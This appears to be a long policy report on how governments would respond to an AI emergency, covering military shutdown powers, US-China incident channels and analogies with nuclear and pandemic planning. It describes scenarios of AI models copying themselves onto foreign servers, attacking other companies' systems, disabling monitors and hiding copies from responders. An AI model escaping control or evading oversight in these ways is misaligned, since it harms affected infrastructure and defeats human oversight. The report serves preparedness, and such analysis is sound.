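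| A check of the original evidence | Yes, and it reportedly did |

Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, in an article carried by The Western Journal, that the chatbot "probably shouldn't have been used in the way that it was being used". He is right that a specialised tool might have done better, but analysts will keep using whatever is on their computers. Perhaps 80,000 people in the Pentagon used AI before its AI platform, GenAI.mil, arrived. By September, up to two million people a week were using the platform, the Pentagon's AI chief said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. With that many users, even rare mistakes will happen often.

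Officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines covers this work across the military and the intelligence agencies. Before anyone acts on an AI-assisted report that could lead to the use of force, a second analyst should read the original evidence without the AI's summary. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons works on the same principle.

### An off switch for the Pentagon

On 12 September 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called on the Pentagon to make sure it could immediately shut down AI systems built into US defences. She made the demand to Fox News, according to the Russian state outlet RT. RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet, also reported the demand that day.

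The demand is reasonable, but it leaves the Pentagon to work out which systems commanders could switch off during a battle and what would replace them. Commanders would need to know this beforehand, because an armed drone that loses its software may simply land, while an air defence system without its software may leave a ship unprotected.

A more detailed proposal, in the Washington Examiner opinion article *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, is that the government keep the contractual and technical authority to stop a mission-critical system, freeze an approved version or return to an earlier one. The article also proposes that the government be able to continue essential operations if its relationship with the supplier breaks down. Such a breakdown occurred in 2026, when the Pentagon began removing Claude from its work.

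A civilian shutdown law could also conflict with military contracts. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, the Department of Homeland Security would not have to consult the defense secretary before ordering a shutdown. If the military was using the model, the department might order a company to shut it down while a Pentagon contract forbade the company to do so without approval. Congress could avoid this by adding the defense secretary to the officials who must be consulted and stating whose order takes priority.

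### Planning for more advanced AI

In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Congress asked it to develop policy for AI more advanced than any current system, including artificial general intelligence, and to examine what rivals are doing. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, about two weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's report.

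This is the clearest sign that Congress wants the military to think beyond present systems. But the committee's job is only to forecast and recommend, so it would not provide a commander, an order or a team for an emergency. Its report could still make a contingency plan easier to write, especially if it settles which part of the military would respond to a rogue AI system.

US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and carries out cyber operations abroad, is the obvious candidate. It could be asked to disable a model on a server that the FBI and diplomats couldn't reach. In 2020, it reportedly took similar action against TrickBot, a network of more than a million infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. The operation disrupted the network for a short time before that year's election, but the criminals soon began to rebuild it.

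A capable AI system might recover faster than the criminals did. Cyber Command would also need to be confident it had found the right machine, because an attack on a server in China or Russia could look like the start of a larger conflict. General authority to conduct cyber operations is therefore not a sufficient plan for this case. The president and the command would need to agree on what evidence was enough and who would warn the other government.

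### China's military

China's armed forces have said since at least 2019 that warfare is becoming "intelligentised", meaning that AI will shape how armies fight. In April 2024, China reorganised its military technology branches and created separate forces for cyberspace and information support. Either force could play a role in an AI emergency, though this is an inference from their general duties.

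China also took a public position on controlling military AI in a 2021 paper for the United Nations, which urged countries to keep weapons under human control and make sure that people could suspend their operation at any time. This is close to what Luna demanded of the Pentagon, but it is a recommendation to all countries and doesn't show what Chinese officers have to do.

China's government has clearer legal power to take over private property than an American president does. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilisation. The Emergency Response Law provides for troops to help in civil emergencies. Together, these laws might let the military take over a private data centre or support the civilian officials in charge of one. But the military is so secretive that even a long search for a published AI plan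 would reveal little about whether it had one.

### Should the military take charge in a crisis?

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for putting the national security state in charge. He argues that superintelligence will be a decisive military technology and that a start-up is no more suited to controlling it than it would have been to building the atomic bomb. He also argues that private companies can't protect their model weights against a determined foreign state and that their chief executives are not accountable to voters. He expects the government to run a project with a proper chain of command, probably with the companies as partners.

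Drawing on decades at the Pentagon, Maginnis sees the Anthropic dispute as the first battle over who controls the century's most powerful military technology, not an argument over a contract (*Pentagon's AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military tech*, 2026).

Aschenbrenner's argument about security is convincing, because the military has experience guarding dangerous things, can work through the night and has clear rules on who gives orders. His argument about accountability is weaker, because military secrecy would also make it harder for voters and Congress to see what the government was doing with the system.

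In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could make it easier to seize power illegally. Today a leader attempting this needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems did their work, a small group could act without them. The researchers worry particularly about AI systems that are loyal to one person, and about a few leaders having sole access to the most capable models. They recommend, among other things, that military AI systems refuse illegal orders.

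Military custody could make that danger worse, even if it began as a sincere response to an emergency. A president who took over a company's model to contain it could also use it, and might find reasons to keep it. Davidson and his colleagues can't show how likely this is, since no government has had such a system. But Congress could reduce the risk by setting an end date for any takeover and requiring a vote to extend it.

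The armed forces may also be poorly suited to the technical work. If they had used a chatbot to read a ship's manifest and got it wrong, they might be no better than the developer at judging what a rogue model was doing. A military takeover of an American AI laboratory could alarm other countries, and a rival might not believe that the soldiers had entered only to shut a system down.

A more sensible plan would follow the nuclear annex, which gives the lead to whoever has custody of the source of danger. The Pentagon would lead when one of its own AI systems failed. A civilian official would lead when a company's system failed, with troops available to guard buildings or provide power and communications. Cyber Command would act against a server abroad only on the president's order, and only if other ways of reaching it had failed or would clearly take too long. The handover would be hardest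 if a company's model had also spread into military networks, because both the Pentagon and the civilian official could claim the lead, and the company's engineers would be needed in two places at once.

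## How would states warn one another?

Governments have agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, but no worldwide treaty requires a warning when an AI system escapes or breaks into foreign computers. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. The table compares what they have published about it with what older arrangements require.

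| Arrangement | What a state must do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline (1963) | Keep its end of the line working and pass messages to its leader, but not send any | Promptly |
| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents (1971) | Report an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war | Immediately |
| Convention on early notification (1986) | Warn countries that fallout from an accident might reach | At once |
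| Convention on assistance (1986) | Answer a request for help, though it may refuse | Promptly |
| US-Soviet risk reduction centres (1987) | Staff an office that sends agreed notices, such as missile launches | At least 24 hours before a launch, under a 1988 agreement |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | Tell the WHO about an event that may be an international emergency | Within 24 hours of assessing it |
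| US-China AI channel (2026) | Nothing published | Nothing published |

### Nuclear hotlines and accident agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The two governments then set up a teleprinter hotline. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked a US Navy ship, the Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying there only to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet Union might have thought the United States was joining the war.

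The hotline let each leader decide whether to send a message. The 1971 agreement required each country to warn the other of certain events, including unidentified objects on missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. A country whose weapon is involved in an accident must also try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it.

Each country judges for itself whether an incident could lead to nuclear war. After NORAD's false alarm in 1979, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter about an error he had apparently learned of from the press. American officials could reply that they had found the mistake within minutes and so had nothing to report.

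The risk reduction centres opened in 1988 and mostly handle routine notices, so the staff know the line works. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use them for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration reportedly used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia stopped sending most notices about its nuclear forces in 2023, when it suspended the New START arms treaty, but said it would keep announcing missile launches.

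The two conventions of 1986 were a response to the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. Countries adopted both conventions that September at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body for nuclear safety and inspections. Under the first, a country must report the time, place and nature of an accident, then supply details such as radiation readings and the weather. It must also have a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The second lets a country ask others for experts and equipment.

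Neither convention sets a penalty for states that fail to warn others. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, at levels too low to harm anyone. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source and never reported an accident.

### The International Health Regulations

The health regulations include the clearest test for when to send a warning. Officials ask four questions about an outbreak:

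1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. Even a single case of a few diseases, such as smallpox or SARS, must also be reported. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify the WHO.

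The WHO can act on press reports or other information without waiting for a country to notify it. It can ask the country to confirm the information, and the country then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. The WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency, after consulting the country and a committee of experts. The country can't veto the declaration, but the WHO can only recommend what governments should do next.

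Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

Governments have often reported late. SARS appeared in November 2002, but China took about three months to tell the WHO, and that delay helped persuade governments to write the current regulations. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. The next day they asked China to confirm it, and they received an answer on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but nobody published the full sequence until 11 January.

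Countries that report promptly may also suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of Covid-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had banned travellers from southern Africa. A country that reported an escaped AI model could face similar measures, such as a ban on the developer's products.

### What the United States and China have promised

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's text uses "AI" throughout. The American text schedules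 the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text says "in November".

Neither of the quoted passages requires a country to use the channel. The White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would qualify or what each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent later described it as a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments may have settled the details privately.

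China and the United States also seem to want different things from the arrangement. At a press conference on 28 September, a journalist asked whether China had accepted the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. Xinhua reported that he also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

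The first US-China AI dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led it, both have direct access to their presidents. But running an emergency line through trade talks is risky, because a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. China has also left calls on other lines unanswered. Its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon.

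It is unclear whether the second exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November. On 24 November, the law scholar Gilad Abiri published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the Chinese outlet Caixin, which described the meeting as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of the meeting by early December.

Presidents Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which might generously count as the exchange. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets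 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions.

### Allies and international bodies

Few published rules require allies to warn one another about AI. The strongest are in the European Union, where an authority that learns of a significant cyber incident must, where appropriate, tell other affected member states. Australia, a close US ally, heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, not from the US government, which may not have known about it. The two countries' intelligence agencies share a great deal in secret, so they may have unpublished arrangements for AI.

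The international network of AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, lets government testers compare methods. Its members have no published duty to report incidents to one another, and China isn't a member. The United Nations set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither is an emergency service. Since 2024, the UN has kept a directory of officials to contact about serious cyber incidents. More than 100 countries have joined it, and using it is voluntary.

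General international law may require more than any of these. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships, partly because it had not warned them about mines in its waters. Lawyers could argue that a government that knows about a dangerous AI system must likewise warn the countries at risk, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

### An American model on Chinese servers

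Suppose an American company discovers that its unreleased model has copied itself onto rented servers in Guizhou, a Chinese province with many data centres. The copy has begun to probe the computers of a nearby power company. The table shows each government's position.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it would call | The Chinese end of the new channel, if it is working; otherwise the foreign ministry, through the US embassy | The American end of the channel, or the State Department through its own embassy |
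| What a specific agreement requires it to disclose | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the other side would need to know | Where the copy is, when it arrived and how to stop it safely | Whether the copy is still running, what it has attacked and whether anyone has copied the file |
| Why it might stay silent | China could seize the weights | It could keep the weights |

The last row is the main difficulty. If American officials asked China to switch off the servers, they would also tell it where to find one of the most valuable files in the world, and they could not check afterwards that nobody had kept a copy. They might therefore prefer to have Cyber Command attack the servers secretly, but if the Chinese noticed, that would be much more dangerous than asking.

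China might find the model first, because it requires companies to report serious cyber incidents within hours. Its officials would see an American AI system attacking a Chinese power company and could easily conclude that the US government had sent it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, sees no clear way for either government to convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The US could misjudge China too. In spring 2026, the US military reportedly came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of an AI error.

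An early American call would be the best evidence of an accident, because an attacker would be unlikely to reveal where its own weapon is. The first message could be short. It might give the servers' addresses, state that no US agency had put the model there, and advise the hosting company to disconnect the machines before examining them. It need not describe how the developer built the model or what else the model can do.

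Both governments would need to prepare before they could make such a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff to the channel. American officials can't pass on a warning that a company hasn't given them, and no general federal law requires companies to give one.

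If the servers were in Germany, the US government would have less reason to hesitate. The FBI could call German police directly. It could also ask Germany to preserve the servers' data through the 24-hour contact points under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which both countries have joined. These contact points are for criminal investigations, so officials might first have to decide whether a model that copied itself had committed a crime, or whether anyone else had. The company might still want to delay the call, for fear that Germany would restrict its other products.

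If the countries were reversed, the model's location might not indicate a problem, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and American companies legally run them every day. China would have no reason to report a copy in Virginia unless it knew that the copy was behaving dangerously, and the American company running it would probably notice the problem first.

### Agreements drafted in advance

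Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, proposes that governments draft agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes cooperation possible. It sets three conditions. Countries must settle the scope, main duties and wording beforehand. The agreement must come in parts, so that governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis. Those who carry it out must be ready to use existing means of enforcement. Crossing an agreed "red line", such as using AI to design a biological weapon, could then trigger a specific procedure.

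Its main precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft was ready years before governments agreed to adopt it, which shows that a draft can survive until governments are willing to act on it. But the negotiators were not working in an emergency, and they were amending a successful treaty whose members already reported to one another.

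The Chernobyl conventions are a better precedent for Chatham House's case. The IAEA had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting cross-border releases in 1985, but few governments had acted on them. After the accident, experts used the guidelines to draft both conventions in less than four weeks, but the conventions came months too late for Chernobyl. An AI agreement adopted only after a crisis would help only with the next one, so governments should have contact points and a standard format for the first message in use beforehand.

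Chatham House also wants quicker measures that don't need a treaty. The network of AI institutes could provide teams of experts to help one another's governments during an incident, starting with allies that already share intelligence. Diplomats could set up private channels for the worst hours of a crisis, when large international meetings would be too slow. A team of allies would be easier to assemble than one that included China, but without China it would be little help with the servers in Guizhou.

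The strongest objection to any such agreement is that rivals won't reveal a capability in order to report its failure. Chatham House acknowledges "strong incentives against transparency" in governments as well as companies. The drafters of the early notification convention faced the same problem, and made reporting compulsory for civilian reactors and most other nuclear facilities but voluntary for nuclear weapons. Governments would probably demand a similar exemption for military AI, so a promise to report every serious incident is unrealistic.

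The objection is much weaker once the damage has crossed a border. Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl, and Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. When the victim already knows something is wrong, silence no longer protects the secret and may make an accident look like an attack. The 1971 agreement also shows that rivals can report an accident without explaining how the weapon works.

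A useful AI agreement would therefore give governments a right like the WHO's to ask a country about a suspected emergency. If China found an unfamiliar AI agent inside a power company, it could ask the United States whether an American developer was missing one, and the US government would have to give a first answer within 24 hours. US officials would need to be able to reach the main developers within that time, and they could practise with a simulated alert.

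## How far does the comparison with nuclear and biological planning hold?

The comparison is useful for designing institutions but is a poor guide to how the hazard will behave. A government can copy the way reactor operators declare an emergency, or the WHO's right to ask a country about an outbreak, because these arrangements depend mostly on people, laws and telephones. But it can't assume that an escaped AI model will behave like a missing bomb or a virus.

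| Property | Nuclear weapons and reactors | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material that inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Hardly any, because a small sample can grow | Chips, but not weights |
| Ease of copying | Slow and expensive | They multiply in a host or a laboratory | Quick, exact and almost free |
| Detection | Instruments pick up radiation | Patients fall ill, sometimes weeks later | Often only through computer logs |
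| Owner | States for weapons, licensed operators for reactors | Laboratories for samples, nobody for an outbreak | Mostly private companies |
| Speed | Minutes for a missile, hours or days for a reactor | Days to months | Minutes to weeks |
| Measure of severity | Radiation dose | Infection and death rates, uncertain at first | None agreed |
| Everyday dependence | Electricity from reactors | None | Growing, and responders depend on it too |
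| Action against the response | None, though a thief may resist | Evolution, without intent | Possible, and perhaps deliberate |

### Counting, copying and detection

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors look for missing nuclear material by comparing a plant's records with what the plant holds. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A state can hide a whole plant from inspectors, but a theft from a declared store leaves a gap in the accounts. Someone who steals an AI model's weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

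Chips are easier to count, because training a frontier model takes so many of them. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the clusters used for this may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. With a register of large computing sites, officials would know where someone could train such a model and where to start looking for a stolen one. But Toner adds that a high-end gaming chip can often run a task that needed a world-class cluster a couple of years earlier. A plan that relied on the register would therefore need a date by which officials must have some other defence.

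AI resembles a pathogen more than a weapon in how it spreads. A government looking for one lost bomb can stop when it finds it, but responders who find one infected person or one copy of a model have to keep looking, and may never know whether they have found the last. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) makes a similar comparison when it proposes a "digital immune system" of defensive AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and contain anything unusual. A plan for an escaped model should protect the likely victims while the search continues, as health officials do by vaccinating people during an outbreak.

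Responders to an AI crisis would have one advantage over epidemiologists. Viruses mutate as they spread, but copies of a model start out identical. Unless somebody retrains the copies, investigators can recognise the model's file, and a weakness they find in one copy probably exists in the others.

The first copy of an escaped AI model is harder to find than a radioactive release, because fallout sets off instruments in other countries, whereas a rented server running the model looks much like the servers around it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes the same point about misuse. It calls an approach based on nuclear verification "no longer sufficient" because no company sees the requests when somebody runs a model on local hardware to help develop a weapon.

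Even a developer can miss what its own models are doing, as OpenAI did in July. Hugging Face, the victim, has since improved its alarms so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A national plan needs the same round-the-clock cover, with victims, cloud companies and developers detecting and reporting incidents.

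### Ownership, speed and severity

Governments own nuclear weapons and command the people who guard them. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a nuclear reactor is a better comparison than a nuclear weapon. Like a reactor's operator, an AI developer could classify the emergency and call the authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require this of operators because they need a licence to run a reactor, but an American company needs no licence to train a model. A government that wants the same from AI developers would need a new law, a contract or a voluntary promise.

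An AI emergency could also move at several speeds. An agent can copy a file or break into a server within minutes, but weeks may pass before anyone notices. Pandemic planners can more often wait for a committee to meet, whereas an AI plan should let engineers take some steps, such as cutting an agent's internet access, immediately and without approval. Ministers would keep the slower and more disruptive decisions.

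Nuclear responders share units for measuring radiation and a seven-point international scale for rating accidents. Even with that scale, Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. In a biological emergency, doctors may need weeks to estimate how deadly a new disease is. AI has no scale comparable to the nuclear one, and developers' danger thresholds differ. Until governments agree on a scale, a plan has to rely on a list of observable warning signs.

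### Dependence and resistance

Nuclear reactors are a closer match for AI than viruses are, because people use what reactors produce. Eliminating a virus takes away nothing people use, although the measures against it can be very costly. Before the Fukushima accident, reactors supplied almost a third of Japan's electricity. Japan had taken them all offline by May 2012 and had to import more fuel to replace that power.

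Responders to an AI crisis may need the same technology as the attackers. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that safety restrictions on American models hindered Hugging Face's defence. A plan could arrange beforehand for trusted defenders to use models without those restrictions. It could also exempt those models from a general shutdown unless they were the source of the danger.

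Nuclear and biological planning offer little help with a hazard that might deliberately resist the response. Thieves and terrorists resist deliberately, but bombs and viruses don't, even though a virus can evolve resistance to a drug. A capable AI system might read responders' messages, disable monitors or hide copies of itself before anyone looked for them. This danger still lies mostly in the future, since no public account from 2026 describes responders who found an agent and then couldn't stop it.

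Counter-espionage is a better comparison for this problem, because investigators assume that the suspect may be listening. Responders to an AI emergency would need telephones and computers that the AI system could not reach, and their exercises should include someone playing the system. Governments would also have a good reason to keep their search methods secret, but that reason doesn't extend to the name of the lead agency or the law it would use, which companies need to know.

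### A pilot study of what governments could improvise

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of an AI response governments could put together during a crisis. The five researchers, members of a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, ask which abilities would be useful in many different futures. They object to planning around the most likely risks because experts disagree so widely about AI. Britain's security risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years.

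1. **Scenarios.** They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, biological attack or accident, cyberattack, and the concentration of power in a few hands. For each kind they picked three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. The features for loss of control were whether a few actors or many have the AI capability, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has improved itself. If several scenarios fitted, they took the most severe.
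2. **Capabilities.** They listed 65 things a government might need to do. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.
3. **Ratings.** For each capability in each scenario, they asked whether the scenario called for it, whether a competent government could field it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.

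The full exercise would have meant rating 65 capabilities in each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 combinations. The team rated only 13 capabilities, each at most twice. The share of needed capability that a government could not improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyber crises.

The ranking makes sense because health agencies and cyber teams already exist, and much of their work would be useful whether or not AI caused the emergency. No agency has a comparable routine for regaining control of a model. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail.

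The percentages deserve little weight, and Mengesha and colleagues call them illustrative. Members of the team built the scenarios and also did the rating, with no panel of outside experts. They wrote down their reasons before their scores, which discourages careless answers but doesn't remove shared assumptions. They assumed that any supporting capability was missing, which probably raised the figures, and that the government was generally competent, which probably lowered them. The number of indispensable capabilities varied as much within one kind of crisis as between kinds, so a different choice of scenarios might change the ranking. It is also unclear whether the percentages are shares of all cases or only of those where the capability was needed. The paper counts 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

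Mengesha and colleagues got a more useful result when they tested different goals a government might have, such as avoiding harmful side effects or insuring against the worst case. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. They therefore recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allies, both of which take few resources. A lead institution would be useful in nearly any AI emergency but would seldom be enough to end it. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing models already in use did best, at 32%.

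### Should AI planning copy nuclear control?

Several prominent people in AI have proposed nuclear-style control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2023 that a body like the IAEA could oversee AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a non-proliferation strategy to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. Their argument is strongest for attacks that need to succeed only once, such as a pandemic started by one group with the right model, because punishing the group afterwards would not help the victims.

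The nuclear record is also somewhat encouraging. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts only ten countries that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

Critics usually reply that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so controls would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison also raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular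 industries.

These objections are good ones against a permanent control regime but weaker against emergency control. A delay of a few months is little to gain from decades of diplomacy, but if a model's weights were stolen, even a few weeks could give hospitals and power companies time to fix the flaws that the model might exploit.

In a RAND study, Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right model for governing AI depends on how it develops. Nuclear governance would suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. Internet governance would suit AI that poses little risk. If dangerous AI became cheap to build, he would look to genetic engineering, where scientists agreed to pause some experiments in the 1970s and wrote safety rules before resuming.

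The US experience with encryption is a useful warning about trying to control something that anyone can copy. Officials tried to restrict the export of strong encryption software, but determined users got it anyway. The weakened versions made for export left security flaws that engineers were still finding decades later.

Parts of Vermeer's different futures already exist side by side, so a planner can't wait to see which one arrives. The newest models need enormous data centres, while anyone can download a somewhat less capable open-weight model. His study is also about governing a technology over many years. An emergency plan could use nuclear-style control for the few sites that train the newest models and public-health methods for models already in circulation.

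Toner explains why the same government might need both a policy aimed at the frontier, which keeps moving and always requires a great deal of computing power, and one aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, which takes less computing power every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

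She instead treats the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one as an "adaptation buffer", which governments would use to strengthen their defences, for example by screening DNA orders or stockpiling protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also recommend adaptation, because controlling who has AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

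Toner accepts that the buffer might be too short, and says she wouldn't much like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. Her idea still gives planners a starting date, which they lack. When a company's tests show that a new model can help a novice make a pathogen, health officials could begin preparing for the day when everyone has such a model. She also exempts loss of control from her argument, so she isn't arguing against the power to shut down a model.

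In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They reject non-proliferation because it relies on a few companies to keep dangerous models locked away, so a single leak would defeat the policy.

Cybersecurity is their best example. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and the main remedies were better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and they are free to download. Because defenders can use them as well as attackers, they have become a standard part of defence.

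The columnist Derek Thompson takes the opposite view, arguing that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect, and that this justifies government restrictions on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such restrictions tend to grow, and that they burden companies that have done no harm. They also concede that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

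The July attack offers some support to both camps. Hugging Face's own defences stopped it, as advocates of resilience would predict. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected developers to catch dangerous behaviour in low-stakes settings, long before they trusted a system with anything important. The attack began in a low-stakes test and still reached another company. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that some measures they favour, including releasing open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

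Resilience and control are less opposed in an emergency than they appear in the debate. A hospital with good backups still benefits if someone switches off the AI agent attacking it. Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly that emergency powers let governments act on predicted harm, restrict people who are not to blame and bypass normal democratic procedure. A narrow shutdown law, debated in advance, would address much of that concern.

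### Would another kind of plan fit better?

The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that defending against AI is turning out to be more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than non-proliferation. Most governments would take a similar approach by default, because they would use their cyber plans in an AI crisis. Cyber responders know how to isolate computers, preserve evidence and warn other targets. But their plans have weak triggers, which often require visible damage.

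Financial markets have a clearer trigger. US stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to decide whether the fall is an emergency. This happened four times in March 2020. Developers could build a similar automatic stop for an AI agent that suddenly tries to reach thousands of outside computers, provided they can measure its activity as reliably as exchanges measure share prices.

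Governments also have legal powers over banks that they lack over AI developers. US regulators can take over a failing bank on a Friday and often reopen it by Monday, so customers keep access to their money. The largest banks must plan for their own failure and identify the services that need to continue. A similar requirement for AI developers would show which customers a shutdown would hurt most. But bank examiners already know the companies they supervise, while officials sent into an AI company might spend the first day finding out who could help them.

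Finance is a poor model for communication. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House as saying that governments built their response networks only during the 2007–08 financial crisis. They did the same after the WannaCry cyberattack and during Covid-19.

Aviation is a better comparison than nuclear or biological planning. On the morning of 11 September 2001, US air traffic managers ordered every civilian aircraft to land. Nobody had given such an order before, but controllers guided about 4,500 aircraft to safe landings, most of them within two and a half hours. They could improvise because they were already in radio contact with the pilots, who were used to following their instructions. No official has that kind of routine contact with the people running AI systems.

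The table gives the most useful model for each element of a plan.

| Element | Best model | What to borrow | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reactors, with automatic halts from finance | A list of conditions that start the response before anyone is hurt | Engineers know much more about how reactors fail |
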